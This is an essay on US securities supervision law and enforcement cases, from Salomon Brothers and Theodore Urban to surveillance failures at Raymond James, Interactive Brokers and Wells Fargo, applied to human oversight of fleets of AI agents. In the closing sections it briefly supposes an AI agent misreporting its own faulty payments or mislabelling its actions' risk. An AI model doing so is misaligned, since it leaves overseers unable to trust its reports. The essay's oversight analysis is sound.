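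The software worked and the alerts reached the right desk, but the clients still lost money and the firm was not liable. That should worry anyone who hopes to copy the standard. The judge thought the firm could reasonably rely on branch managers because they were experienced, licensed and personally liable for doing the job badly. A deployer that sends its alerts to a second AI model couldn't use that reasoning, since the model has no licence or career to lose.

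### Design, operation and resources

A prohibition alone is a weak system of supervision. Catalano describes a 1963 case against Sutro Bros., a New York firm that had banned its salesmen from arranging a type of loan for customers and had disciplined some who disobeyed. Others hid what they were doing. The SEC said the firm should have had "more specific and self-executing procedures" to discover the loans. The case predates the statutory defence, but the same point applies to AI agents. An instruction not to pay unapproved accounts is a policy that needs a control to enforce it, such as a payment system that rejects those accounts.

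Tribunals also look for evidence that people followed the procedures. Longstreth quotes a compliance chief who asked a branch manager whether he reviewed his monthly statements. "Yes, I just sign them and pray," the manager said. An auditor who only counted signatures would have accepted his. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Raymond James Financial Services, Inc* describes how the firm's software reported multimillion-dollar transfers involving an account held by a broker's wife, and nobody followed up. The SEC charged the firm with failing to supervise.

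Lack of time is a weak excuse. Sutro's managing partner pleaded a "tremendous administrative burden" and still lost. But tribunals consider the resources checking requires when they decide how much of it a firm should have planned. In the Dean Witter case, an expert whom the judge found persuasive said it would be an unreasonable drain on resources to require compliance staff to keep monitoring every account they had already referred to a manager.

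In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2013), FINRA proposed a firmer limit on workload, a presumption that one principal could not reasonably supervise more than two offices of supervisory jurisdiction. The final rule omits this presumption.

Arthur Huff's case supports selective review less strongly than it appears to. Huff, a compliance officer at the brokerage firm PaineWebber, inherited many files, including one on a Miami broker named Dennis Greenman. Feldman's *In the Matter of Arthur James Huff* recounts that colleagues had already looked into Greenman and cleared him, so Huff monitored his accounts only selectively. Greenman defrauded clients of more than $7 million.

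The SEC cleared Huff in 1991, but the four commissioners split evenly on the reason. Two thought he had acted reasonably, although his performance was "less than exemplary". The other two thought he was not Greenman's supervisor. Roberts, one of the two who thought Huff had acted reasonably, later called the case difficult to make sense of (*Failure to Supervise Liability for Legal and Compliance Personnel*, 1992). At most, then, two of the four commissioners accepted selective monitoring, and they did so for someone with limited duties.

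### Red flags

A supervisor can rely on routine checks until something suggests that they aren't enough. In the Reynolds case, the SEC demanded the "utmost vigilance whenever even a remote indication of irregularity" came to a supervisor's attention. Later decisions use the slightly softer phrase "particular vigilance", but a red flag still changes what counts as reasonable. Checking a 5 per cent sample of Dana's email may be enough until a customer calls to ask about a trade he never ordered, but indefensible after that.

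The reasonable-supervision standard can be demanding. In August 1992, a stranger gave George Kolar, who managed Dean Witter's Detroit area, information about a broker named Turner. By Kolar's account, as set out in an SEC judge's initial decision, he told his own supervisor immediately, interviewed Turner and checked tax documents as instructed, reported the results, and heard nothing more. The SEC still held that he had failed to supervise Turner reasonably, suspended him from supervisory work for six months, and fined him $20,000.

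Reporting a problem upward can be enough for someone with less power. In 1989 the SEC cleared Louis Trujillo, a branch manager's assistant. He could not discipline the broker, but he pressed the manager to act and then went to the firm's director of surveillance. Schapiro (1993), then an SEC commissioner, said that someone whose job is to respond to wrongdoing, not just identify it, must generally also take steps to make sure it has stopped. An engineer who can switch off an AI agent is closer to Kolar's position than to Trujillo's.

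But not every alert is a red flag. Dennis Peterson took over the Hayward branch from Auwinger in September 1994 and received two compliance inquiries about Oberholzer's clients in his first three months. He told the compliance staff that he had not been there long enough to form his own view of one account. The judge thought this answer was reasonable and said that two inquiries did not make it unreasonable for Peterson to believe what Oberholzer told him.

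### The hindsight objection

Those two inquiries look much worse to anyone who knows that Oberholzer was a fraudster. Suppose 1,000 accounts each draw two inquiries in a quarter, and ten of them involve churning. For a manager looking at one of these accounts, the chance of fraud is 1 per cent. When a fraud comes to light, the tribunal sees evidence about one of the ten but not about the 990 harmless accounts, and both inquiries now look like obvious warnings.

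The statute makes this worse because every case under it requires a violation, so tribunals never hear about supervisors who made the same choice but whose brokers happened not to commit one.

SEC commissioners have long said that violations can occur despite reasonable supervision. Commissioner Schapiro said the law does not require a "guarantee against violations", and that the test is whether the supervisor's response was reasonable given the information available at the time. In another case, Commissioner Unger warned against mistaking a wrongdoer's cleverness for a supervisor's failure, and the Dean Witter judge relied on that opinion.

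Catalano argues that the SEC's approach is arbitrary, gives more credit for reacting to wrongdoing than for preventing it, and shifts responsibility from firms to employees who are less able to carry it. In a second 1963 case against Sutro, the commissioners accepted that an office manager had taken no part in an illegal share sale and had taken steps to check it, but still decided that the facts "should have called for a more searching inquiry". Catalano heads a law firm's broker-dealer practice, so he is not a neutral observer, but the decision does sound like hindsight.

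Longstreth's speech gives the best reason for being strict anyway. Managers whose pay depended on commissions often protected their most productive brokers, and an SEC study of options trading found a local breakdown of supervision in nearly every significant fraud it examined. Such managers have a financial motive to overlook red flags, and a defence that always excused them for not noticing would strengthen that motive.

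A fairer test would be how often the same warning had turned out to be harmless, which a firm could try to estimate from its closed alerts. But that estimate depends on the accuracy of the original reviews, and Auwinger's replies would have led to Oberholzer's accounts being counted as harmless. Someone would first have to reinvestigate a random sample of the closed alerts. Written reasons for a threshold or sampling rate also help if they date from before the first incident, when nobody yet knew which warning would matter.

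### What is practicable when software can read everything

The phrase "insofar as practicable" has attracted little attention. The Dean Witter judge, Longstreth and Schapiro all left it out when summarising the defence. The phrase matters more now that software can read every message a firm captures and every action an AI agent logs.

Decades before such tools existed, Longstreth cited the *T. J. Hooper*, a case from about 1932. The court held that tugboat owners could be negligent for not carrying radio receivers, even though most owners carried none. On that view, common practice is evidence of what is reasonable but doesn't settle the matter, so a firm can't defend a crude word list merely by showing that its competitors' lists are just as crude. The Dean Witter judge gave industry practice much more weight, so a firm today could find support for either position.

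Hoyle's argument against sampling is strongest here, because a firm that refuses to buy a good, cheap tool will struggle to say that detection was impracticable. But detection also requires investigating what the tool flags. If better software flagged 2,000 more accounts a month for possible churning, and each took three hours to investigate, the firm would have 6,000 more hours of work a month, enough for about 40 full-time staff. The firm could practicably run the scan but might not be able to investigate every flagged account, in which case it could reasonably investigate the most serious cases and a random sample of the rest.

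Unread alerts can count against a firm, which could tempt some firms to buy weaker software. The defence's condition about the system should remove that temptation, because a firm that chose not to look when it practicably could would have no defence.

"Practicable" could require more supervision of AI agents than of brokers. The statute covers prevention as well as detection, and while a firm can't stop a broker during a phone call, a deployer can often easily make an agent's payment wait for approval or cap its size. After a large loss, a deployer would struggle to argue that reading a sample of the logs the next morning was all it could reasonably have done.

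## When individual supervisors are held liable: from Salomon Brothers to Urban and after

Failing to supervise can end a supervisor's career, even when the firm can pay a fine and stay in business. Section 15(b) applies to anyone who had the wrongdoer "subject to his supervision". That plainly covers a branch manager. It is much less clear whether it covers a lawyer or compliance officer who learned of the problem but had no power to fire anybody. Two cases have dominated the argument over this question.

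### Salomon Brothers, 1991

Paul Mozer ran the desk at Salomon Brothers that traded US government debt. After his desk submitted some enormous bids, the Treasury barred each bidder from bidding for more than 35 per cent of an auction at any one yield. The SEC's *In the Matter of John H. Gutfreund, Thomas W. Strauss* (1992) describes how he got round the limit. On February 21, 1991, the Treasury auctioned $9 billion of five-year notes. Salomon bid the maximum, $3.15 billion, in its own name, then submitted two more bids of the same size in the names of customers who knew nothing about them. It ended up with 57 per cent of the notes. Mozer had a clerk write fictitious trades to make it appear that the customers had bought notes and sold them to Salomon, and told the clerk to stop the usual confirmations from reaching the customers.

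One of the false bids surfaced by accident. A company related to one of the customers had bid in the same auction, so the Treasury wrote that it would treat the two as a single bidder in future, and sent Mozer a copy of the letter. On April 24 Mozer showed it to his boss, John Meriwether, and admitted to that one bid. Meriwether asked whether he had done anything similar before or since. Mozer said no, although he had submitted a second false bid in the same auction.

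The next morning, Meriwether told Salomon's president, Thomas Strauss, and its chief legal officer, Donald Feuerstein. Early the following week, the three met the chairman and chief executive, John Gutfreund. Feuerstein said that the bid was a criminal act and that the firm should report it, though it probably had no legal duty to do so. Everyone left the meeting believing that Strauss or Gutfreund would tell the government, but neither did until August 9.

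Nobody investigated Mozer either. Meriwether thought the matter had passed to his superiors. Strauss thought Meriwether and Feuerstein were handling it, Feuerstein expected the government to give instructions once it had the report, and Gutfreund assumed the others would do whatever was necessary. Meanwhile Mozer submitted unauthorised bids in two more auctions, the first on the day Meriwether told Strauss and Feuerstein. Gutfreund and Strauss restrained Mozer once, telling him in June not to bid aggressively. They were responding to press reports about a different auction, in which they thought Salomon had behaved properly.

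The three executives settled in December 1992 without admitting or denying the findings. Gutfreund paid $100,000 and agreed never again to serve as chairman or chief executive of a firm the SEC regulates. Strauss paid $75,000 and accepted a six-month suspension from the industry. Meriwether paid $50,000 and accepted a three-month suspension. Salomon had already agreed to pay $290 million.

The SEC penalized Meriwether even though he had reported the problem within a day. It agreed that reporting it was the right first step but held that he remained Mozer's direct supervisor until somebody told him otherwise. He and the others could easily have had someone question the clerk and read the paperwork from the February auction, which would have revealed the second false bid. They could just as easily have taken Mozer off customer bids for a while, or had someone check those bids with the customers.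 When several supervisors know about misconduct, the SEC expects them to agree on who will do what.

### How a lawyer became a supervisor

Feuerstein had urged Gutfreund and Strauss several times to report the bid. But he did not order an inquiry, recommend limits on Mozer, or tell the compliance department, which he oversaw, about the bid. The SEC chose not to charge him and instead published a report on what someone in his position should do.

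The SEC said that a lawyer or compliance officer becomes a supervisor by having enough responsibility for an employee's behaviour, or enough "ability or authority to affect" it, not merely by holding the job. Feuerstein met this test because senior managers had brought him in to help decide how the firm should respond, and had relied on him before to direct its response to misconduct. Once he was involved, he had to act or know that others were acting. If management ignored his advice, he should have considered going to the board, resigning or telling regulators.

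"Ability to affect" is a very broad phrase, because anyone whose advice colleagues usually follow has some ability to affect what they do. The test is also awkward because it puts a lawyer whom managers trust with a crisis at greater risk of liability than one they never consult.

### Theodore Urban and the broker nobody supervised

Theodore Urban was general counsel of Ferris, Baker Watts, a regional brokerage firm, and also ran its compliance department. In late 2002 the firm recruited the broker Stephen Glantz with an $800,000 signing bonus. Many of Glantz's customers soon held large amounts of one thinly traded stock, Innotrac, often bought with borrowed money. One of these customers was a young widow who understood little about investing. Glantz had classified her account as institutional so that it would attract less scrutiny.

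The SEC's *In the Matter of Theodore W. Urban* (2010), an initial decision by Judge Brenda Murray, shows how little supervision Glantz received. He divided his time between Ohio and Baltimore. One manager was supposed to watch his retail accounts and another his institutional ones, but neither did. The firm's software worked, and in Glantz's first month, 16 of the 25 accounts it flagged at the Ohio branch were his. But the branch manager, who earned a percentage of what Glantz brought in, took no significant action that year.

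The compliance director, Patricia Centeno, distrusted Glantz almost from the start. In May 2003 her department warned several people in writing, including Urban and the chief executive, that supervision of Glantz had broken down. Urban spoke to Glantz and his managers, visited the Ohio branch, and accepted assurances that the managers would watch Glantz more closely. In December 2004 compliance staff phoned three of Glantz's customers and found that they knew nothing about recent trades in their accounts. Urban then recommended that the firm dismiss Glantz.

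Louis Akers, the head of retail sales, refused to dismiss Glantz, loudly enough that someone several offices away came to shut the door. His department brought in at least 70 per cent of the firm's revenue, and the chief executive habitually deferred to him. Akers offered to supervise Glantz himself under a 13-point plan. Urban still preferred dismissal but went along with the plan, and Akers never supervised Glantz. Glantz left at the end of 2005 and pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 2007. The firm paid about $8.5 million to his customers and to the receiver of a fund whose account he had handled.

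Murray found, with evident reluctance, that Urban was Glantz's supervisor. Urban had none of the usual powers over a broker, and she agreed with experts for both sides that the Salomon wording, taken literally, would have given Glantz many supervisors, but she thought precedent required the finding. She then found that Urban had acted reasonably, because senior colleagues whom he had no reason to distrust had repeatedly told him they were supervising Glantz. She also found that he did not have to take the matter to the chief executive or the board, since both would have sided with Akers.

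Her findings of fact are less favourable to Urban than her conclusion. In April 2005 a compliance examiner wrote a memo listing conditions of the plan that Glantz was not meeting, but Urban did not recall seeing it. In June a trading manager warned Urban about possible price manipulation. Neither the manager nor a compliance officer who shared the concern could remember Urban following up. When Glantz resigned, Urban negotiated an agreement under which the firm would say nothing derogatory to regulators about the departure, and Glantz moved to another brokerage. Murray considered Urban honest and thorough, and he did far more than anyone else in management, but a stricter judge might have said he trusted Akers for too long.

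### What the tie left unsettled

The SEC's enforcement lawyers appealed. They argued that supervisors could escape liability "at even the most corrupt firms" if Urban were excused because going to the board would have been futile. Urban, who said he had "lived under a cloud for four years", asked the commissioners to affirm the decision without a full review. The commissioners refused in another order in the same case, the SEC's *In the Matter of Theodore W. Urban* (2010), because they wanted to consider whether people in his position must report problems upward and whether his role as the firm's lawyer affected his liability.

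Three of the five commissioners took no part in the appeal, and the other two disagreed. The SEC's *In the Matter of Theodore W. Urban* (2012) therefore dismissed the case on January 26, 2012, without deciding whether Urban was a supervisor or whether he acted reasonably. The initial decision had found both to be true, but under the SEC's rules a tie leaves that decision "of no effect", so neither finding is a precedent.

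The law firm Cleary Gottlieb said the first of those findings had caused widespread concern in the industry, so its removal came as some relief. But Murray based that finding on the Salomon report, which still stands. A general counsel who faced an executive like Akers could not safely assume that futility was a defence.

### Narrower guidance, and a few more cases

SEC staff tried to ease concerns about supervisory liability in *Frequently Asked Questions about Liability of Compliance and Legal Personnel at Broker-Dealers* (2013). The staff wrote that giving advice or sitting on a committee does not by itself make someone a supervisor. They suggested asking whether the person could hire, reward or punish the wrongdoer, whether the firm's documents gave the person responsibility, and whether he or she could have stopped the violation in some other way. The staff's views do not bind the commissioners.

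FINRA went further in March 2022 with *Regulatory Notice 22-10*, which covers chief compliance officers. FINRA regards their role as advisory. It will charge one under Rule 3110 only if the firm gave the officer supervisory duties, expressly or by implication, and the officer performed them unreasonably. Even then it may decide not to. A charge is more likely if the officer ignored several red flags or if customers were harmed. It is less likely if the officer had too little staff or budget, an excessive workload, duties that overlapped confusingly with someone else's, or too little time to prepare for a new line of business, especially if the officer told the firm's leaders about such problems. FINRA will also consider whether it would be better to charge the firm, its president or a manager closer to the problem.

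FINRA rarely charges compliance chiefs. From 2018 to 2021, it charged them in 28 of nearly 440 supervision cases, and in 18 of those 28 the compliance chief was also the firm's chief executive or president. If FINRA had about 3,300 member firms with one compliance chief each, that is roughly one charge a year for every 470 compliance chiefs.

The notice does not cover staff responsible for preventing money laundering. Carlton Fields' *Chief Compliance Officers Beware* describes a case in which the SEC accused a compliance chief of aiding a firm's failure to report suspicious trades. The law firm thinks the SEC may have done so partly because the compliance chief was also the anti-money-laundering officer, whose job included making sure the firm filed those reports. If so, the charge was based partly on a specific duty, much as FINRA's approach would require.

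Regulators have continued to bring a few cases against individuals. Jarvis (2025), in *Compliance Chiefs' Enforcement Risks Didn't Ease Up In 2025*, reports that regulators pursued one compliance chief that year for failure to supervise, and that experts expect the Trump administration to use that theory of liability less. Hedge Fund Law Report's *CCOs Remain on FINRA's Radar* examines two 2026 FINRA settlements with compliance chiefs accused of neglecting duties their firms had assigned them. SEC enforcement actions fell again in fiscal 2025, although Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup* (2026) says individual accountability remains a focus.

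Lying to regulators is a separate and more straightforward ground for liability. Proskauer's *SEC Cites Falsified Compliance Records in Two Recent SEC Settlements with CCOs* lists it alongside taking part in the misconduct and failing entirely to do the job.

### Authority, knowledge and follow-through

The same three questions recur in the cases and guidance, in different words: whether the person could change what the wrongdoer did, what the person knew, and whether the person made sure someone acted on that knowledge. The table applies these questions to two people from each firm. Patrick Vaughan was Akers's deputy.

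| | Authority | Knowledge | Follow-through | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meriwether | Mozer's direct supervisor | An admitted false bid | Told his superiors, then waited | Three-month suspension, $50,000 penalty |
| Feuerstein | Helped direct the firm's response | The same bid | Pressed for disclosure but not for an inquiry or limits | Critical public report, no charge |
| Vaughan | Could fire brokers | Repeated warnings from compliance | Promised better supervision, opposed dismissal | Six-month suspension from supervising, $50,000 penalty |
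| Urban | Could advise and investigate | Suspicions, then evidence of unauthorised trades | Urged dismissal, then relied on Akers | Case dismissed after a tie |

How much follow-through is enough depends partly on what the supervisor knows. Salomon's executives knew about an apparent crime and needed to act at once. For most of 2003 and 2004, Urban had only a colleague's suspicions, which turned out to be right, and Murray thought inquiries and reminders were a reasonable response. A supervisor may not settle the matter in either situation by accepting the suspect's word. The SEC thought Mozer's admission was a reason to doubt his claim that he had done nothing else.

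Authority causes the most disagreement. FINRA asks whether the firm gave someone the job of supervising, which people can usually find out in advance. The SEC considers the person's influence, which often becomes clear only after something has gone wrong. However, FINRA's approach could let a powerful executive avoid liability by keeping his or her name out of the procedures. FINRA also recognizes implied duties, which reduces that risk but brings back some of the uncertainty.

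### Does personal liability make supervisors act?

The best argument for personal liability is Longstreth's point that managers often gain from protecting their most productive brokers. Glantz helped raise the Ohio branch manager's share of the branch's commissions from $34,834 to $61,558 in the year to February 2004. A fine on the firm falls mostly on its owners, so it does little to change that manager's incentives, but the threat of losing a licence might change them.

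But the threat has to reach the right people. The Ohio manager faced no government action, and Murray noted that Vaughan was the only one of Glantz's undoubted supervisors whom the authorities had called to account. Urban, who had tried to get Glantz fired, spent years defending himself. InvestmentNews' *Lawyer who spotted broker fraud rewarded with SEC ordeal* (2012) reported that the investigation lasted five years. Urban never received a penalty, but Murray thought he had lost work, money and reputation because of the investigation.

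Akin Gump's *Clarity for Supervisory Liability* reports that many commentators thought the SEC was penalising Urban for doing his job, and that compliance staff are normally the SEC's allies. McGuireWoods' *SEC Supervisory Liability FAQs* (2013) reports that Daniel Gallagher, then an SEC commissioner, wanted guidance so that compliance staff "won't be afraid to be zealous because they'll be tagged as a supervisor". A cautious lawyer who had followed the Urban case might send one carefully worded memo and stay off the credit committee to avoid being treated as a supervisor.

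It is hard to know how many people have reacted like that. FINRA's figures suggest that a compliance chief is unlikely to be charged, but they leave out investigations that end without a charge, and being investigated can be most of the punishment. FINRA has begun to address this burden. Morgan Lewis reports that FINRA's enforcement staff must now give updates at least every 90 days and discuss their findings before deciding whether someone broke the rules.

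On balance, liability makes the most sense for people who can stop the misconduct but have a reason not to, and the least for advisers, because they can often reduce their own risk by getting less involved. FINRA's notice comes closer to this division than the Salomon report does.

### One person and 300 agents

Suppose a company puts an engineer, Sam, in charge of 300 AI agents that issue refunds. One agent pays $4,000 to an account that belongs to no customer, and over the next day the others make a hundred similar payments. Section 15(b) probably wouldn't apply to Sam, because it covers failure to supervise a "person", and an AI agent isn't one. But the company or a future regulator might still want to hold Sam responsible, and the brokerage cases suggest when that would be fair.

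Sam would need the power to stop payments immediately across the whole fleet, because a fault in one agent may be present in every copy. If Sam can only recommend a pause and the head of operations refuses because customers are waiting, Sam is in Urban's position and the head of operations is in Akers's. The head of operations should then bear most of the blame for the later payments. If Sam has the power to stop payments but only emails a manager, Sam is more like Meriwether.

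Giving Sam that power creates a problem that brokerage firms have in a milder form. A firm that restricts one broker loses only that broker's business, but pausing the fleet stops every refund. If Sam is liable for pausing too late and gets into trouble for pausing unnecessarily, neither choice is safe. The company should set out in advance which events justify a pause and protect anyone who orders one in good faith.

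Sam also needs information that does not come from the agents. Asking the faulty agent whether it has made other wrong payments would be like asking Mozer whether he had submitted other false bids. Sam should be able to check the bank's records, search for the same error in every agent's work, and see recent changes to the model and its instructions. If the vendor altered the model overnight without telling anyone, it would be unfair to blame Sam for the first bad payment, but Sam would have a much weaker excuse for not knowing about the problem after seeing the alert.

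Most such arrangements would probably fail for lack of time. If each agent logs 300 actions an hour, the fleet logs 90,000. Monitoring software that flagged one action in a thousand would send Sam 90 alerts an hour, which would take seven and a half hours to review at five minutes each. Working alone, Sam could clear 12 an hour. Holding Sam liable for missing one of the other 78 would be hard to justify, and the staffing and workload factors in FINRA's notice also weigh against it.

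The notice also suggests that Sam should tell the company's leaders in writing that the queue is unmanageable. They could then hire more reviewers, run fewer agents, or decide which alerts can wait and record why. If they did nothing, responsibility for the backlog would move to them. Sam would still have to act on any serious alert he or she had read, and pause agents if he or she had the power to do so.

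The agents also keep working when Sam goes home. Four senior people at Salomon knew about the false bid, and each left the investigation to somebody else. A company with several shifts, an outside vendor and a separate security team could easily make the same mistake. Each serious alert should have one named owner, who stays responsible for it until another named person accepts it.

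## Enforcement against firms: weak email review, alert backlogs and misconfigured surveillance

When regulators find that a brokerage firm failed to supervise properly, the firm usually accepts a penalty and published findings. According to these findings, some firms chose the wrong items to review or had too few people to handle the alerts. Others ran software that never received the data it needed, or had staff who did business where the firm could not see it. Several firms had more than one of these problems.

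Many of the cases concern money laundering, where the firm watches its customers more than its brokers. A firm that suspects a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Much as in email review, software or a periodic report flags activity for an analyst, who either closes the matter or escalates it.

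### Choosing the wrong items to review

Raymond James Financial Services had about 6,100 brokers in more than 3,000 branches. From December 2007 to September 2017, it supervised their email mainly with software that searched for words and phrases from a lexicon, and a team of principals at head office read the messages it flagged. According to FINRA's *Report about Raymond James Financial Services, Inc* (2025), the firm's public disciplinary record, the lexicon was badly suited to detecting the kinds of misconduct the firm had already seen among its staff.

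AltsWire's *FINRA Fines Raymond James $2 Million for "Flawed" Email Surveillance* reports that the lexicon could not pick out, for example, emails about brokers who were in financial distress, borrowed from customers or lent to them, or promoted penny stocks against the firm's rules. On the day of the FINRA settlement, Pennsylvania's securities regulator fined the same firm $125,000 over a case of borrowing from customers. A branch manager had taken the loans without approval and hidden them on his annual compliance forms.

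The firm did not regularly test whether the lexicon worked. FINRA found that the firm was mainly concerned with reducing false positives, not with checking that the system caught every kind of problem email. That concern is understandable because most alerts are false, but a firm that measures only false alerts can improve its figures by deleting a useful phrase, and the figures will not show the problem emails it then misses.

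About 1,300 brokers, roughly one in five, worked in branches with their own email servers, and the firm applied only part of the lexicon to their messages. Its surveillance did not cover some headquarters staff who served customers. The firm also failed to add enough reviewers as email volume grew.

Until January 2013, the firm's branch managers also reviewed email by hand, but brokers chose which messages to copy or forward to them. FINRA called this an "honor system", and a broker who was defrauding customers had good reason not to forward the evidence. When the firm ended the manual review, it did not ask whether the lexicon was good enough on its own.

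As a result, millions of emails received no meaningful review. One broker sold customers about $1 million of fraudulent notes outside the firm's supervision, and at least 16 email conversations contained evidence that could have alerted his manager. About two years after the last customer invested, the software flagged two relevant conversations, but the firm still failed to detect the fraud. A better word list would therefore have helped only if staff had also reviewed the alerts better.

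FINRA objected to how the firm had chosen which emails to read. It fined the firm $2 million and required it to go back through the affected emails for signs of violations. Even after a failure on this scale, FINRA let the firm review a sample instead of every email.

Other firms also let the people they were monitoring decide what reviewers saw. Interactive Brokers, an online firm that handled about 800,000 trades a day, asked customers whether an outgoing payment was going to themselves or someone else. According to FINRA's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver and Consent* (2020), the firm did not verify the answers and kept accepting them even after it learned that some were false. Its only dedicated tool for spotting insider trading mainly monitored customers who had identified themselves as company insiders.

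A deployer would repeat this mistake if it let an AI agent label its own actions as routine or risky and then reviewed only the ones it labeled risky. Even an honest agent that misunderstands a payment may also misjudge how risky it is. The label should come from something the agent does not control, such as the amount, the recipient or the type of tool.

Reviewing only the largest items can also miss small overcharges that add up. In 2024, state regulators settled with Raymond James Financial Services and its sister firm, Raymond James & Associates, over a minimum commission that took an unreasonable share of small trades. In some cases the commission took all the proceeds of a customer's sale. Florida's regulator counted about 270,000 such trades over five years and more than $8.25 million in excessive commissions, or about $31 a trade. The firms agreed to repay customers at least that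 much with interest and to pay $4.2 million in penalties and costs.

The firms also agreed to include every share trade, whatever its size, when checking for excessive commissions, which suggests that the earlier checks had skipped small trades. A single $31 overcharge can reasonably be ignored, but the losses become large when one setting repeats it 270,000 times. AI agents that share a model or a set of instructions are likely to produce errors of this kind, so a deployer would need to add up small losses with the same cause before deciding that they were low risk.

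### More alerts than people could handle

Interactive Brokers also shows how a backlog builds up. Its analysts did about 18,000 account reviews in 2010 and about 80,000 in 2016, but its team of anti-money-laundering analysts grew only from four to six between 2013 and 2016. If those six did all the reviews in 2016, each did about 53 every working day, or one every nine minutes.

The reviews were also hard to do well. The firm ranked its foreign financial customers by risk and checked the riskiest ones monthly and the safest ones yearly. This was a reasonable risk-based design, but the monthly check relied on a spreadsheet that grew from about 2,400 rows to 7,600 in a little over three years and could take an analyst ten days to read. It gave only summary figures, so the analyst had to open several other systems to understand a transaction. The firm also had no proper way to look up earlier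 investigations of the same customer.

Analysts coped by closing reviews with standard phrases, which one compliance manager called "efficient". Over three years, they used such phrases to close more than 460 reviews of a man running a Ponzi scheme. He had told the firm that he earned at most $250,000 a year, yet he deposited more than $14 million and regularly lost over $100,000 a month. He lost nearly $16 million of investors' money through trades at the firm and later received an eight-year prison sentence.

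In this case, several types of report repeatedly flagged the right customer. On paper, the firm had reviewed his account hundreds of times, so a count of completed reviews would have made him look like one of its most closely supervised customers. A deployer that measures an overseer by the number of alerts closed would encourage the same perfunctory reviews. It could instead watch for identical explanations, very short review times and repeated alerts about the same agent.

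The firm's managers knew about the workload. In 2015 a compliance manager wrote that "we are chronically understaffed", and a year later that the team was "barely able to review" some reports. He also had little time to check the work of his staff, most of whom were new. The backlog lasted until 2020. The firm's internal auditors tested the anti-money-laundering programme every year but did not assess whether it had enough analysts or whether they were reviewing the reports properly.

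FINRA fined Interactive Brokers $15 million for failures between January 2013 and September 2018. The SEC (2020) fined the firm another $11.5 million for not reporting suspicious trades, and penalties from three regulators totaled $38 million. The firm has since hired dozens of staff, automated its surveillance reports and introduced a system for tracking investigations.

FINRA fined Raymond James's two brokerage firms a total of $17 million in 2016 because their controls against money laundering had not kept pace with their growth between 2006 and 2014. The firms relied on a patchwork of procedures spread across departments, and had no report to flag unexplained transfers from customers' accounts to accounts connected with employees. A broker took about $1 million from an elderly customer, and the branch manager failed to detect it. One of the firms had settled a case over its anti-money-laundering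 procedures in 2012 and had agreed to certify that they were reasonably designed.

According to Davis Polk, the brokerage arm of the Swiss bank UBS cut its anti-money-laundering staff from 41 to 29 between January 2008 and May 2011, while investigations were becoming more numerous and complex. Alerts piled up and the firm reported suspicious activity late. FINRA found that analysts at Morgan Stanley often closed wire-transfer alerts without investigating them enough, or without recording what they had done, because the firm had put too few resources into the work.

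A firm can fail to review its alerts even when there are few of them. Between December 2011 and December 2015, software at Central States Capital Markets, a small firm, produced 103 alerts, or about one every two weeks, about the accounts of a customer who was running an illegal lending business. Nobody reviewed any of them. The firm had also ignored the customer's earlier fraud conviction. It agreed to pay $400,000 to resolve the first criminal charge against a brokerage firm under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law.

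Manual review can fail too. FINRA's *August 2017 Disciplinary Actions* (2017) describes a firm whose software settings were too narrow to detect unsuitable trading, so individual supervisors reviewed the transactions by hand. FINRA found that there were too many transactions for a supervisor to notice patterns. Someone who looks at each trade separately may approve every one and miss that a customer is trading the same funds far too often.

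### Data that never reached the software

Wells Fargo Advisors switched to a new version of its anti-money-laundering software in January 2019. The software was supposed to produce alerts for certain wire transfers to or from 160 countries that the company considered high or moderate risk. But the list of countries used one set of two-letter codes and the wire data used another, and the new version, unlike the old one, did not translate between them. Ukraine, for example, is UA in the first set and UP in the second.

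According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wells Fargo Clearing Services, LLC* (2022), the codes differed for about 100 of the 160 countries. For 42 of these, the software still worked because the code in the wire data happened to match that of another country on the list. For the other 58, it could not produce alerts. The firm still received alerts about roughly 100 countries, so the system would have looked normal to a manager checking the queue.

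The firm had not tested the new version well enough before using it or monitored it closely enough afterwards. FINRA discovered the fault in September 2019, during a routine annual examination, by asking about transfers that seemed to meet the criteria for an alert but had not produced one. By then the software had missed about 1,708 transfers. After staff reviewed them, the firm had to file at least 25 suspicious activity reports, on average 157 days late, covering sums from $29,980 to $2.5 million.

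The firm found another gap itself. From April 2017 to May 2019, its software did not properly receive wire data in certain situations, including days when banks were closed but brokerage firms were open. The fault affected only 11 days, but it suppressed about 658 alerts. The firm told the SEC about it in December 2020 and filed at least nine more reports, some of them more than three years late. It paid $7 million to settle both matters. The SEC (2022) notes that it had already brought a case against the firm in 2017 for failing to file at least 50 reports on time. Confusing instructions from managers caused those earlier failures, so correcting the instructions would not have revealed a mismatch in country codes.

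Most software tests run on an ordinary day would probably miss a fault that appears on 11 days in two years. AI agents' logs may also have gaps that appear only in unusual conditions, such as when a tool times out and the agent switches to a backup that keeps no log. Checking the logs against an independent record every day would be more likely to catch these gaps than occasionally planting a violation.

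Morgan Stanley's monitoring software did not receive important data from several of the firm's other systems between January 2011 and at least April 2016, which weakened its monitoring of tens of billions of dollars in transfers. FINRA learned of the firm's failures through examinations and fined it $10 million in 2018 for the missing data, the poorly investigated alerts and weak monitoring of penny stocks. UBS had a similar gap in its data on foreign-currency transfers. Its failures occurred between 2004 and 2017, and it paid $14.5 million to three regulators.

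At Interactive Brokers, programming errors dropped hundreds of high-risk accounts from the spreadsheets that analysts were supposed to read. A compliance manager reported one error in 2015, and the firm took more than 14 months to fix it. In 2018 the firm found more accounts that the error had excluded. The manager complained that programmers would not repair the reports "until the situation hits emergency status". He suggested assigning programmers to the surveillance team or buying another company's software, but the firm rejected the purchase.

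The firm also created gaps deliberately. To reduce false alerts, it told analysts not to review third-party payments to customers in China, Hong Kong and Macau if the customer had received money from five or fewer people. It did not assess the risk of this exemption. In less than three years, more than 1,100 payments worth over $64 million reached customers in China without the review that the firm gave other third-party payments. FINRA's guidance on email lets firms skip some alerts if they record why, but a written reason is of little use unless someone has checked a sample of the skipped alerts.

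Automated surveillance can also miss entire lines of business. The two Raymond James firms failed to supervise at least 4.7 million mutual fund purchases between 2012 and 2017, according to InvestmentNews' *Raymond James agrees to $1.8M in Finra fines over supervision failures* (2024). Brokers had placed these orders directly with the fund companies, and many of them never entered the firms' surveillance systems. FINRA's fines also covered failures to report customer complaints.

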